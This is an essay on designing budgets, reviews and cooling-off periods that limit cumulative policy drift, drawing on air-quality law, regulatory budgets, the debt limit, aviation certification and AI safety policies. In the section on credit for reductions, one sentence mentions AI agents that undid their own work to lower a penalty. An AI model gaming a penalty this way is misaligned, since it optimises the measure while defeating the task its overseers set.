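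The baseline is the concentration on the date when, for most purposes, the first company applies for a major permit in the area. Stensvaag (2011), a law professor's study of the programme, describes the process that sets these dates as random and chaotic. Suppose two valleys both start at 10 micrograms, and the permitted increase is 20. A company applies straight away in the first valley, but nobody applies in the second for twenty years, during which traffic and small workshops add 6 micrograms. The first valley's limit is 30 and the second's is 36, because the earlier deterioration became part of the second valley's baseline.

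The current federal rule, *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* in the eCFR, also includes in the baseline the permitted emissions of certain large plants that were under construction but not yet running, so those projects used up none of the budget. A legislature that adopts a retention budget must likewise decide whether to count extensions that the markets have approved but that have not yet taken effect. If it doesn't count them against the budget, sponsors will hurry to win approvals before the budget starts.

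A company that wants to build a large plant must model how much the plant would raise pollution, add the other increases since the baseline, and show that the total stays within the increment. Small sources that never needed a major permit count too. Suppose the increment is 20, two earlier plants have used 8 and 7, and small sources have used 2, which leaves 3. A plant that would add 5 must install better controls, move elsewhere, or get an existing plant to reduce its contribution by at least 2. If pollution exceeds the increment anyway, the state must change its plan to bring it down.

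The applicant does most of this arithmetic, so small increases can go uncounted for years if nobody proposes a large plant. In 2007, EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration New Source Review* proposed changing how applicants calculate how much of the increment has been used. A method that attributes less pollution to each plant allows more plants under the same official increment.

Exemptions for small effects create another gap. When EPA introduced increments for fine particles in 2010, it also set screening levels, below which a plant's impact was considered too small to need closer study. Ten plants just below a screening level can together use up an increment without any of them getting that study, which one large plant could not do. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down central parts of the screening rule, after EPA conceded that the rule gave permit authorities too little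 freedom to examine cumulative effects.

In Class I areas, the officials who manage the land may recommend refusing a permit even if the plant would stay within the increment, though the permit authority makes the final decision. They might object, for example, because the plant would spoil the view. Similarly, a privacy commissioner could object to an extension that stays within the budget of days but covers unusually sensitive records.

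### Credit for reductions

In the air-quality example, one plant could make room for another by polluting less. Whether reductions should restore a budget depends on what the budget counts.

Suppose the budget allows 30 days of total change to how long police can keep location data. Over several years, the markets extend the period from 30 days to 50, return it to 30 because the extra records prove useless, and then extend it to 40 for a new reason.

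| What the budget counts | Days used |
|---|---|
| Net displacement | 10 |
| Path length | 50 |
| Extensions only | 30 |

A gross budget, which counts path length, could not accommodate this history. After the extension to 50 days, only 10 days of the budget would remain, so the markets could shorten the period to 40 but then couldn't change it again in either direction. Although the rule is meant to limit harm, it would have kept half of a known mistake in place. Counting only extensions avoids this, because reductions don't use up the budget, though they don't restore any of it either. That seems the best choice when people worry mainly about movement in one direction.

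Net counting gives full credit for reductions, so it never penalises a correction. It is fairly safe when the budget covers a single rule, although it allows endless reversals, each of which disrupts investigators' work. It becomes risky when the budget covers many rules. Suppose it covers all police records, and the police give up 30 days of parking-permit records they never consult in exchange for 30 more days of location data. The net change is zero, but people have lost privacy. The credit can also encourage cuts that nobody would otherwise want, just as the AI agents undid their own work to lower a penalty.

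The air-quality rule restricts such exchanges. A new project at an existing plant needs a full review only if the project increases emissions significantly and the plant's net emissions also rise significantly. The plant may subtract recent reductions when it calculates the net figure, a process known as netting. Suppose a new boiler emits 60 tons of sulphur dioxide a year and the plant closes a furnace that emitted 35. The net increase is 25 tons, which is below the threshold of 40, so the project does not need a full review.

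According to eCFR, the reduction must come from the same plant and fall in a window that opens five years before construction begins. It must be enforceable, and the authority must not already have relied on it for another current permit. It is measured from the plant's actual or allowed emissions, whichever is lower, so a plant gets no credit for giving up permission it never used. The reduction must also have roughly the same significance for public health and welfare as the increase it offsets. The parking-permit exchange would fail this last condition, if someone was willing to judge which records matter more.

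### Budgets for the burden of regulation

Governments have applied net budgets to regulation. Canada introduced its one-for-one rule in 2012–13 and wrote it into law in 2015. When a new regulation adds administrative costs for businesses, such as filling in forms, the responsible department must remove an equal cost elsewhere within 24 months. It must also repeal an existing regulation for each new one that adds such costs. Ministers can exempt tax rules, obligations they have no discretion over, and exceptional cases such as emergencies.

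Departments can save reductions and use them later within the same ministerial portfolio. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Annual Report for the 2024 to 2025 Fiscal Year*, departments added about $1.8 million of annual burden in 2024–25, and reductions they had saved earlier immediately offset $1.3 million of it. They removed $11.9 million in the same year. Since the rule began, the annual burden has fallen by a net $91.6 million, and there are 276 fewer regulations.

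Meanwhile, the number of separate administrative requirements on businesses rose 15 percent, from 129,860 in 2014 to 149,312 in 2024. The Secretariat cautions that costs haven't necessarily risen, since the count doesn't measure how much each requirement costs to meet. The count also includes requirements from independent agencies, which the one-for-one rule does not cover. Still, a government can meet a budget for one quantity for more than a decade while a closely related quantity grows.

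The larger omission is everything other than paperwork. The Government of Canada (2025) acknowledges that the rule counts only certain kinds of burden. Twenty-one major regulations from 2024–25 had estimated total costs of $50.4 billion and benefits of $76.2 billion. The cost total isn't directly comparable with the $1.8 million, because it covers many years and the $1.8 million is an annual figure in 2012 dollars, but the difference is enormous. Many of these regulations may be excellent, but the budget does little to limit them.

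The United States tried something more drastic in 2025. Executive Order 14192 requires ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one and a total cost for new rules "significantly less than zero". In the first eight months, according to OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, agencies took 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones, saving $211.8 billion. (OIRA is the White House office that reviews regulations.)

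In that count, any final action with a total cost below zero qualifies as deregulatory, however minor, but an action that adds costs qualifies as regulatory only if it is also "significant". GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) reports that 428 of the 646 actions were guidance documents, policy letters and internal papers. The Treasury claimed 61 percent of the savings without changing any regulations, mainly by withdrawing obsolete tax guidance. The Department of Homeland Security claimed $47.7 billion, and its actions included repealing chemical-security rules whose legal authority had expired in 2023.

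New regulation seems to have slowed. Economically significant final rules fell from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025. Presidents usually issue many rules in their last year, so first years make a better comparison. Biden's first year had 70 and Obama's had 54, but the first year of Trump's first term had 23. An administration that wants fewer rules would also probably issue fewer without a budget.

A net budget can leave room for very expensive rules, as the 2026 figures show. American Action Forum's *Renewable Fuel Standards Rule Leaves a Mark* (2026) reports that agencies had so far claimed $1.1 trillion in savings from 22 deregulatory rules that year. Four regulatory rules had added $41.6 billion in costs, more than $38 billion of it from a single rule on renewable fuels, which used up about 3.5 percent of the claimed savings. That rule may be worth what it costs, but the budget doesn't test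 this, and the people who pay more for fuel may not be the ones who gained from the other rules. The totals also depend on how rules are classified. A later edition of American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) criticised an aviation rule that the agency had first labelled regulatory and that later counted as deregulatory, although the publication called its purpose "plainly regulatory".

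Each of these budgets gives agencies credit even for cutting things that had little effect. Before granting credit for a shorter retention period, a designer should therefore check that the police were using the records they propose to give up.

### Who may spend it

If anyone can draw on a common budget, whoever applies first gets most of it. American states may decide how to allocate air-quality increments, and they have mostly let companies use them in order of application. In the retention example, the first seven sponsors could use nearly the whole budget in under two years, leaving almost nothing for a later extension that would help solve far more crimes.

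Separate budgets stop one user from taking everything, but the total grows if each new user gets a full share. This happened when Apple added new types of data. If five agencies keep copies of the same location data and each may double its retention period to 60 days, together they may use 300 agency-days of storage. A legislature can avoid this by fixing the total first and then dividing it, so that a new agency's share comes out of the existing agencies' shares.

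A decision market could ration a common budget by raising the adoption margin as the budget runs down, though poor forecasts of the gains would lead to poor rationing. Suppose the first extension needs a predicted gain of half a point and each later one needs a tenth of a point more. As assumed earlier, the first extension adds two points and each later one adds 10 percent less than the one before. The first six would then pass, but the seventh would add only 1.06 points, just short of the 1.1 required. About seven days of the budget would remain for a more valuable proposal.

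Whoever spends the budget should not also control its size, since markets that favour longer retention would favour a larger budget too.

### When the limit itself keeps rising

Legislators can raise a budget as easily as they created it. They might raise the limit to 66 days when the retention period reaches 60, and to 73 when it reaches 66. The limit then drifts just as the retention period did, with only some extra votes along the way.

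The best-known example is the US debt limit, which caps how much the federal government may borrow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* (2025), Congress has modified it 104 times since the end of the Second World War, or about once every nine months. Twenty-two of those changes came after 2000. The latest, in July 2025, raised the limit by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion. The limit doubled over the 1990s to nearly $6 trillion and doubled again in the 2000s to over $12 trillion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Ceiling Q&A*.

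Since 2013 Congress has usually suspended the debt limit instead of choosing a higher figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025) counts eight suspensions. When a suspension ends, the limit resets to cover whatever the government borrowed during it, so Congress accepts the new limit before anyone knows what it will be. In January 2025 the limit returned at $36.1 trillion.

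Counting the increases overstates the drift, because the limit is set in dollars and the economy keeps growing. Debt subject to the limit fell from 118 percent of national income in 1946 to 32 percent in 1981, even though Congress kept raising the limit. By 2025, the debt had risen to 125 percent.

The debt limit also has the unusual defect of applying after Congress has made the tax and spending decisions that determine the debt. By the time borrowing reaches the limit, refusing to raise it would prevent the government from paying bills it already owes. Few legislators will carry out that threat, but making it still does harm, as in 2011, when the dispute slowed the economy. A retention budget, by contrast, applies before a change takes effect. If legislators refuse to extend retention beyond 60 days, police continue under the existing rule, so a threat to refuse is much more credible.

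Even a limit that always rises can have some effect. Congress has sometimes attached other policies to a debt limit increase, and the 2023 law that suspended the limit also restored caps on part of federal spending. A large increase postpones the next debate for years, while small increases bring it back so often that approval may become routine.

### Making the limit harder to raise

The usual reply to this objection is to entrench the limit, making it harder to change than an ordinary law. A constitution might require a two-thirds vote or a referendum to raise it. The debt limit has no such protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Debt and the Debt Limit in 2025*, the House of Representatives approved its version of the 2025 increase by 215 votes to 214, as part of a much larger bill.

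Entrenching a limit fails if the rule that protects it is easier to change than the limit itself. In 2010, Hungary's parliament used a two-thirds vote to repeal the four-fifths requirement for drafting a new constitution. The protection must cover the voting rule, the baseline and the method of counting. Otherwise, a majority that cannot raise a 60-day limit could get around it by excluding weekends from the count.

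Air-quality law suggests that a budget can hold for a long time if raising it is moderately hard. A state can double the increase in sulphur dioxide allowed in an ordinary area by moving the area to Class III, but only if local governments representing most of the residents agree. By the early 2000s, no area had been moved to Class III. The consent requirement may not be the only reason, since cleaner technology and other pollution laws also left more room for growth. Still, the example shows that a legislature can create a budget without raising it every year.

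Entrenchment blocks good reforms along with bad ones. Suppose a new kind of fraud takes three months to detect, so there is a strong case for keeping data for 90 days. If changing the limit requires a two-thirds vote in a chamber of 99, then 34 members can hold it at 60 days against the other 65. They may also demand something unrelated in return for their votes. A minority that benefits from the old limit will be hardest to persuade when circumstances have changed the most.

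A legislature can reduce that disadvantage by entrenching the limit in one direction only, so that a longer retention period needs two-thirds of the votes and a shorter one needs a bare majority. The people who write the rule must then know which direction is dangerous. They can make a reasonable guess for surveillance, but for an interest rate or a parking charge, a change in either direction could turn out to be wrong.

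## Reviewing the total periodically against an old baseline

An institution that doesn't know in advance how much change is too much, or which direction is dangerous, can judge the result later through periodic reviews. Reviewers compare the current policy with an old baseline and decide whether the whole series of changes was worth making. Reviews don't block changes made between them, so their value depends on how far policy can move in that time and on what the reviewers can do about it.

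The designer should settle the review procedure before the first change, when nobody knows who will gain from the series. The procedure starts with a record of the baseline policy and the reasons for it. Cheap storage removes the reason for a 30-day limit on how long police can keep location data if legislators set the limit because storage was expensive, but not if they thought police should never know more than a month of anyone's movements. The record should also include the forecast behind each extension, so reviewers can check whether the predicted gains appeared.

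The law should fix the review dates, because a ministry that can choose them will tend to choose convenient ones. On each date, reviewers judge the whole package. If the period has reached 94 days, they ask whether 94 days is better than 30. It hardly matters whether the twelfth extension was sensible. The reviewers should also look at related rules, such as which agencies may search the data.

The reviewers have to consider outcomes that the approval measure leaves out, such as privacy. For privacy, they could count the people whose records police held and the searches that led to no charge. They have to weigh these figures openly, but they don't have to convert them into points of welfare.

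Finally, the law must state what follows from a failed review. For example, the period could return to 30 days after six months unless legislators vote for another length. A review that never takes place needs a milder consequence, such as a freeze on further extensions. Otherwise, opponents could end a useful policy by delaying the report.

### What the interval permits

With four 10 percent extensions a year, the retention period can reach 64 days after two years, 94 after three and 202 after five. If reviews are held every three years, the period can more than triple before the first one. Legislators who want a review before the period doubles must hold it before the eighth extension, which could come at the end of the second year.

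Very short intervals also cause a problem, because an extension in force for only three months has affected few cases. Annual reviewers would rely heavily on the same forecasts that got the extensions approved. A designer can combine a fixed date with a trigger, such as a review every three years or as soon as the period has grown by half, whichever comes first. At full speed, the fifth extension would bring the period to 48 days and trigger a review early in the second year. The fixed date still matters when nobody proposes a change, because a rule's effects can change while its text stays the same.

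### Judging an old rule in present conditions

Suppose police solved 40 percent of robberies under the 30-day rule and 46 percent three years later, under a 94-day rule. The extensions may not explain the six-point rise, because the town may also have installed better cameras. A fall to 38 percent wouldn't prove that the extensions had failed either, since thieves may have learned to leave their phones at home. Reviewers need to know how a 30-day rule would perform today, and they can't learn that from the old results.

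Case files can give a rough estimate of what police would lose by going back to 30 days. Suppose police used location data in 1,000 cases they solved last year, and in 940 of them every record they relied on was less than 30 days old. Going back to 30 days would put about 60 of these cases at risk. The real loss could be smaller, because investigators who knew the data would soon disappear would ask for it sooner. It could also be larger, if old records supplied leads that nobody noted in the file.

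Going back to the original 30-day limit may not have the same effect as before, because phones now report their position more often. If the limit was meant to protect privacy, reviewers may have to consider a shorter one, which is another reason to keep a record of the limit's purpose.

Reviewers can reasonably count the losses from going back, but they should list them separately. If returning to 30 days would lower welfare by two points once, because of retraining and new software, and raise it by one point every year, the gains would make up for the loss in two years. Reviewers who look only at the first year would keep almost any policy already in force.

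### Three verdicts and their baselines

| Verdict | Retention period afterwards | Baseline for the next review |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm and re-baseline | 94 days | 94 days |
| Repeal in part | For example, 60 days | 30 days, unless legislators adopt 60 |
| Restore | 30 days | 30 days |

Reviewers can reasonably confirm the current period if 94 days is better overall than 30. With a partial repeal, they can keep what works, such as 94 days for murder cases and 30 for everything else. A partial repeal can also combine several repeals that would each be too small to clear the adoption margin alone.

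But partial repeal can encourage sponsors to extend the period as far as they can before the review. If reviewers habitually split the difference between the current period and the original 30 days, a sponsor who has pushed it to 94 days keeps 62, while one who stopped at 60 keeps only 45. Reviewers should therefore justify the new length by its own effects and ignore how far sponsors had gone.

Restoring the old rule avoids bargaining over a new number, but it discards good extensions along with bad ones. It also lets the markets start extending the period again, and it could be back at 94 days by the next review.

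The choice of baseline matters even more than the verdict. Suppose reviewers accept any period up to 50 percent above the baseline and cut back anything longer. This table shows the period after each review if sponsors always extend as fast as the cap allows:

| Review in year | Baseline stays at 30 days | Baseline resets after every review | Reviewers confirm everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 days | 45 days | 94 days |
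| 6 | 45 days | 68 days | 295 days |
| 9 | 45 days | 101 days | 927 days |
| 12 | 45 days | 152 days | 2,911 days |

In year 6, the reviewers in the middle column find a period of 141 days and cut it by more than half. But because the baseline resets automatically, they have only replaced steps of 10 percent every quarter with steps of 50 percent every three years. The period grows by about 14 percent a year instead of 46 percent, and it still has no upper limit. A budget that renews from the latest level has the same flaw.

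Even reviews against a fixed baseline limit drift only when they take place. Between reviews, 45 days can grow to 141, so an institution that can never accept 141 days also needs a budget that caps the total change.

To keep re-baselining from hiding drift, it should require a positive decision by a body that had the authority to set the original limit. Before deciding, that body should judge the total change from the original baseline, including any part that an earlier review accepted. The old baseline should stay on record so that a later auditor can report the distance from both the old baseline and the new one.

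### The changed-product rule in aviation

Aviation regulators have long dealt with this problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. When the manufacturer develops a new version, it can amend that certificate instead of applying for another. The new version may then qualify under safety standards that are decades old.

As FAA (2000) explained when it changed the rules, fewer products were completely new designs and more were old designs with multiple changes. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) describes the reason for that reform as changes that had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product". The resulting changed-product rule has three categories:

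- **Not significant:** the manufacturer may usually keep using the older standards.
- **Significant:** the changed parts, and any other areas the change affects, must meet the current standards.
- **Substantial:** the manufacturer needs a new certificate, and the whole aircraft must meet the current standards.

A manufacturer can use an older standard even for a significant change if the FAA finds that the newer one would add little to safety or be impractical.

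Under *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations* (eCFR), the FAA considers each change "in context with all previous relevant design changes". FAA's *AC 21.101-1B* (2016), the guidance on applying the rule, gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to increase an aircraft's weight by 5 percent after earlier increases of 4 and 3 percent. The manufacturer must treat the proposal as an increase of about 12 percent.

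The count starts from the last time the manufacturer upgraded the safety standards for the affected area. This is re-baselining, but the manufacturer must show that the area meets newer standards. The equivalent for police data would be to reset the baseline to 94 days only if a 94-day rule could pass the test that legislators would apply to a new law.

The weakness is that the count resets one area at a time, so an aircraft can have up-to-date engines, old doors and a partly updated cockpit without anyone having judged the combination as a new design.

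### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX, the fourth generation, by amending that certificate. The standards applied to the MAX ranged in date from 1967 to 2012, when Boeing submitted its application. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

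The FAA then asked a panel of American and foreign experts, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the flight control system. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed-product process, which worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors such as how pilots respond to several alarms at once.

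One of the new systems was MCAS, software that counteracts the aircraft's tendency to pitch its nose up. Engineers first designed it for tight turns at high speed and later modified it for low-speed flight. The panel's chair said it went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether poor communication had helped people to overlook the consequences, but left the question open.

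The evidence does not establish that fifty years of drift caused the crashes. MCAS was new on the MAX, and its main transformation came during that model's development. The panel did not find that a comparison with the 1967 design would have prevented the crashes. Its findings about how systems interact give stronger support to judging all the changes together.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators evaluate every change in terms of the whole aircraft, including its flight and maintenance crews. It also recommended criteria for recognising when an old design cannot support the safety improvements that the latest rules require. The chair added that an aircraft that complies with every applicable rule may still be unsafe. Like an incomplete welfare measure, compliance can miss part of what it is meant to track.

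### How much of an old design to count

In December 2020 Congress told the FAA to reconsider the rule, including whether to bar amendments to certificates past a certain age. MITRE, a research organisation, weighed the costs and benefits and advised against an age limit. It suggested identifying the standards most critical to safety and deciding for each one how readily manufacturers could use an older version.

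A working group of six aviation authorities reached similar conclusions in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). It also proposed that regulators decide whether a change is substantial by comparing the new version with the originally certified design. A manufacturer could replace this fixed baseline with a later version only if the whole aircraft met all current requirements without exceptions.

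Comparing each new version with the original would be a major change in practice. According to the final report of the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), whose members were mainly industry experts, people had usually decided whether a version needed a new certificate by comparing it with the version it modified. A long series of versions could therefore continue under one certificate as long as no single step was substantial. The committee expected that many approved products, if compared with the original, would be close to the threshold for a new certificate or already over it.

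The committee generally opposed a separate, older baseline, arguing that size alone is a poor guide to how much work a safety reassessment requires. One Cessna business jet had gained up to 87 percent in weight and thrust since its first certificate without needing a nearly complete reassessment. For large aircraft, the committee's alternative test would treat a change as substantial if it had at least three of five characteristics, one of which was a change of more than 45 percent in weight or thrust.

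The committee also warned that a strict rule could harm safety, because a manufacturer that must recertify an entire aircraft to add one safety feature may decide not to add it. It therefore wanted exceptions for safety improvements and a five-year transition. Designs already near or over the threshold could grow by up to another 10 percent in characteristics such as weight and wing area. The exception for safety improvements seems sensible. The extra 10 percent is harder to defend as a safety measure, because it gives a new allowance to the designs that have changed the most, but without it their owners would lose investments they made under the old interpretation.

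The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) proposed a compromise. A later version of an aircraft could become a new baseline if the whole aircraft met a single set of standards without exceptions, but those standards could date from the manufacturer's original application. In one example, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 and plans to finish in December 2029. The changed parts must meet the standards of February 2025, but the new baseline needs to meet only those of February 2023, which would be almost seven years old by the time it took effect.

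The industry's reason is that large projects often outlast an application's five-year validity, and a moving deadline could discourage manufacturers from updating the whole aircraft. One certificate could also have several baselines, because manufacturers develop different branches of the same family. An auditor would then have to check that each new version is compared with its own branch's baseline.

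The FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, according to Aviation Daily's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. In August 2026, the eCFR still contained the old test, and the rule had not been amended since February 2024. More than five years after Congress acted, manufacturers and regulators were still debating which version to use for comparison.

### When AI developers test again

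AI developers face the same decision far more often, because they can improve a model many times a year by fine-tuning it (giving a finished model further training) or connecting it to better tools. Each improvement may look too small to justify a full safety assessment.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to account for fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. From October 2024, the policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

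This trigger counts small steps together. If each model used 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step would come near a factor of four, but the fourth would bring the total increase to a factor of about 5.1. Each full assessment restarts the count, which is less risky here than in the retention example because the assessment applies a fixed standard. It tests, for instance, whether the model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, regardless of how capable the previous model was.

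Anthropic's rewritten February 2026 policy is built around risk reports, which cover the overall danger from its models. Other developers have also moved away from numerical triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version instead covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. A long series of updates with small, expected gains would not fit that example, so catching it depends largely on whether someone applies the general test to the combined gains.

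Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions replaced those figures with regular evaluations and an alert threshold low enough that a model still below it should not become dangerous before the next evaluation. A legislature could set a threshold in the same way. If a period must never exceed 120 days and can grow by a factor of 3.14 between reviews, reviewers must act as soon as they find it above 38 days.

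Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to update their safety report on a model when they have reason to think that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

The numerical triggers let outsiders predict when an assessment was due. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, since a new tool can make a model much more capable without further training. A test based on capability tracks the danger more closely, although the developer usually decides whether an improvement is large enough to count.

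### Asking voters whether to start again

Some American states review their entire constitutions on a fixed schedule. Fourteen of them must ask voters every 10, 16 or 20 years whether to hold a convention that could propose changes to any part of the constitution. New York has held eight of these scheduled votes:

| Year | Result |
|---|---|
| 1866 | Yes |
| 1886 | Yes |
| 1916 | No |
| 1936 | Yes |
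| 1957 | No |
| 1977 | No |
| 1997 | No |
| 2017 | No |

In 2017 about 83 percent of those who answered the question voted no. The pattern is similar elsewhere, and no scheduled vote in any state has led to a convention since Rhode Island's in 1984.

These results fit the claim that periodic reviews become formalities, but they have another explanation. A convention can reopen the whole constitution, so people who want to fix one provision must risk all the others they value. In New York, for example, unions feared losing the constitutional protection of public pensions. On the day they rejected a convention in 2017, New York voters approved an amendment allowing courts to reduce or revoke the pensions of officials convicted of corruption. They were willing to change the constitution but not to reopen all of it. A review that offers partial repeal avoids this problem.

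The votes have occasionally led to major changes. Hawaii's 1976 vote led to a convention, and in 1978 voters ratified all of its amendments, including a limit of two consecutive terms for governors and a new office to look after the interests of Native Hawaiians. New York's 1936 vote led to amendments on labour rights and aid to the needy.

A vote to hold a constitutional convention is of little use if officials can ignore it. Iowa's voters approved a convention in 1920, but the legislature never called one. In New York, about 95 percent of those who answered the question in 1886 wanted a convention, but disputes between the governor and the legislature delayed it until 1894. That convention's constitution allowed later conventions to go ahead after a yes vote without the legislature acting first.

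Reviews that repeatedly confirm a policy may still be meaningful, because the policy may be good, and sponsors may have held back changes they feared would fail. An auditor can learn more by checking whether the reviewers said beforehand what would count as failure, and whether a failed review would take effect without the consent of the people it embarrasses.

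## Cooling-off periods and other limits on pace

An institution can also slow the pace of change between reviews. A cooling-off period is a required wait, either before an approved change takes effect (a delay) or before anyone may propose another change on the same subject (a gap).

The table shows how long police could keep location data if sponsors extended the original 30 days as fast as the rules allowed. Each extension adds 10 percent to the latest approved length.

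| End of year | No wait, four extensions a year | One-year delay, four extensions a year | One-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 days | 30 days | 33 days |
| 3 | 94 days | 64 days | 40 days |
| 6 | 295 days | 202 days | 53 days |

Neither the delay nor the gap limits how long the period can eventually become. With the delay, the period reaches each length a year later, so it gets to 295 days in year 7. The gap slows growth from 46 percent a year to 10 percent, but the period still reaches 295 days after 24 years.

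A delay before a change takes effect gives opponents time to study it, find allies and perhaps go to court, and an election may bring in different decision-makers. But nobody can observe the effects of a rule that isn't yet in force. If a gap between changes starts when the first one takes effect, people can see what it did before they decide on the next.

### How long the gap should be

The gap between changes should last at least until the effects of the earlier change can be measured. Those effects have to occur, and then enough cases have to accumulate to distinguish them from chance.

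Suppose a city has 200 robberies a month, police solve 40 percent of them, and investigations take up to six months. An extension raises the share solved to 44 percent. Analysts need about 2,400 robberies from before the extension and another 2,400 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this increase at the 5 percent significance level. The new cases take 12 months to accumulate and the last investigations can take up to another six, so the gap should be at least 18 months.

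If the extension raises the share by only two points, analysts need about 9,500 new robbery cases to detect the effect, which takes almost four years. For a gain of half a point, they need about 150,000 cases, or more than sixty years. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, so a tight cap on each change can make the wait between changes impractically long if each effect is to be measured first. An extension from 30 to 33 days may never have a measurable effect by itself. The institution could allow larger changes further apart, or allow several small ones and measure their combined effect at a periodic review.

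The gap should also be long enough for the slowest important effect to appear. Extra solved robberies show up within months, but a leak of stored records, or an officer's misuse of them, might not come to light for years. If the gap is only long enough to count solved robberies, sponsors can use the benefits of one extension to argue for the next before any harm has appeared.

Reversals should be exempt from cooling-off periods. If an 18-month gap between changes also applied to reversals, an extension found to be a mistake after two months would stay in force for another 16.

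### Australia's three-point rule for takeovers

Company law has a gap of this kind. In Australia, an investor who wants more than 20 percent of the votes in a listed company must normally make a formal takeover bid or use another approved procedure. Since the *Companies (Acquisition of Shares) Act 1980* (1980), an investor has also been able to add three percentage points every six months. The current version, in the *Corporations Act 2001* (2001), has two conditions:

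- The investor must have held at least 19 percent of the votes throughout the previous six months.
- The purchase must leave the investor no more than three points above the level held six months earlier.

The rule limits the net change in a holding over six months rather than the size of a purchase. ASIC's *Takeovers* (2026), a guide from the Australian companies regulator, gives the example of a shareholder whose holding falls from 19.9 percent to 19.0 when the company issues shares to someone else. Six months after reaching 19.9 percent, the shareholder may buy 3.9 percent at once, because the new total of 22.9 is 3 points above the earlier 19.9. According to the guide, the rule was originally meant to limit how fast investors could gain control without a formal bid, so that the people affected had time to make informed decisions.

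An investor who has just reached 20 percent and then buys as fast as the rule allows can hold:

| Months after reaching 20 percent | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 23% |
| 12 | 26% |
| 24 | 32% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 66 | 53% |

An outright majority therefore takes five and a half years, or five if the investor has already held 20 percent for six months. But control can come much sooner. With 25 percent, an investor can block decisions that require a three-quarters majority, such as changing the company's constitution. *Evaluating Creeping Acquisitions* (Da Silva Rosa, Kingsbury and Yermack, 2015) cites a study of 100 widely held Australian companies in which, on average, holders of only 44 percent of the shares voted in director elections. At that turnout, 23 percent is a majority of the votes cast, although more shareholders would probably vote if they saw a threat.

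Da Silva Rosa and colleagues reviewed about 50,000 shareholding notices from 2003 to 2013 and found 242 investors who had used the rule. The median investor gained three percentage points, at about half the permitted speed. The largest gain was 19.8 points in about three and a half years, close to the maximum of 21. James Packer raised his stake in the casino company Crown from 37 percent in 2009 to 50 percent in 2012. Among investors who appeared to have finished buying, the median holding was 27.9 percent, so most stopped well short of a majority.

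The study found no pressing reason to change the rule, partly because these purchases make it easier for other shareholders to sell. Britain had abolished its own rule in 1998. That rule let investors above a 30 percent threshold add one point a year, so reaching half the votes would take them twenty years. Britain dropped it after a controversy over how Emerson Electric had used it to take control of Astec. Emerson had allegedly pushed down Astec's share price to make the remaining shareholders accept a takeover offer. A slow pace gives little protection if an investor needs only a few more points for control.

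### Approval by two successive parliaments

Some constitutions use a delay to bring in a different group of decision-makers. Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must approve an amendment twice in identical wording, with a general election in between. According to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, the purpose is to protect democracy by leaving time to reflect and to consider the consequences thoroughly. Before a proposal becomes final, voters can also replace the members who supported it.

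One third of the members can call a referendum, held on the same day as the election, on a pending amendment, according to ConstitutionNet. This lets voters decide on the amendment separately from their choice of party.

The length of the delay depends mainly on when the first vote falls in the electoral cycle. These four proposals all waited for the September 2026 election. The dates for the first three come from Karpmyr (2026), *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*, and those for the last from the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026).

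| Subject | First vote | Second vote | Time between votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of parliamentary ombudsmen | June 2023 | 4 November 2026 | More than three years |
| Holocaust denial | May 2024 | 4 November 2026 | About two and a half years |
| Stricter amendment rule and independence of courts | October 2025 | 4 November 2026 | 13 months |
| Abortion, citizenship and freedom of association | May 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Under six months |

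The new parliament approved all four. The delay may still have had an effect, because governments may avoid proposing amendments that they expect the next parliament to reject.

The third proposal makes amendments harder to pass. From April 2027, at least half of all members must support an amendment in the first vote and at least two thirds in the second. The vote count in the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026) shows at least 243 of the 349 members in favour of this change, more than the 233 needed to meet the new two-thirds requirement.

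Researchers disagree about how much such procedures matter. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that a country's amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. But countries often keep the same amendment rule when they adopt a new constitution, so a low amendment rate under the old constitution may partly reflect the rule.

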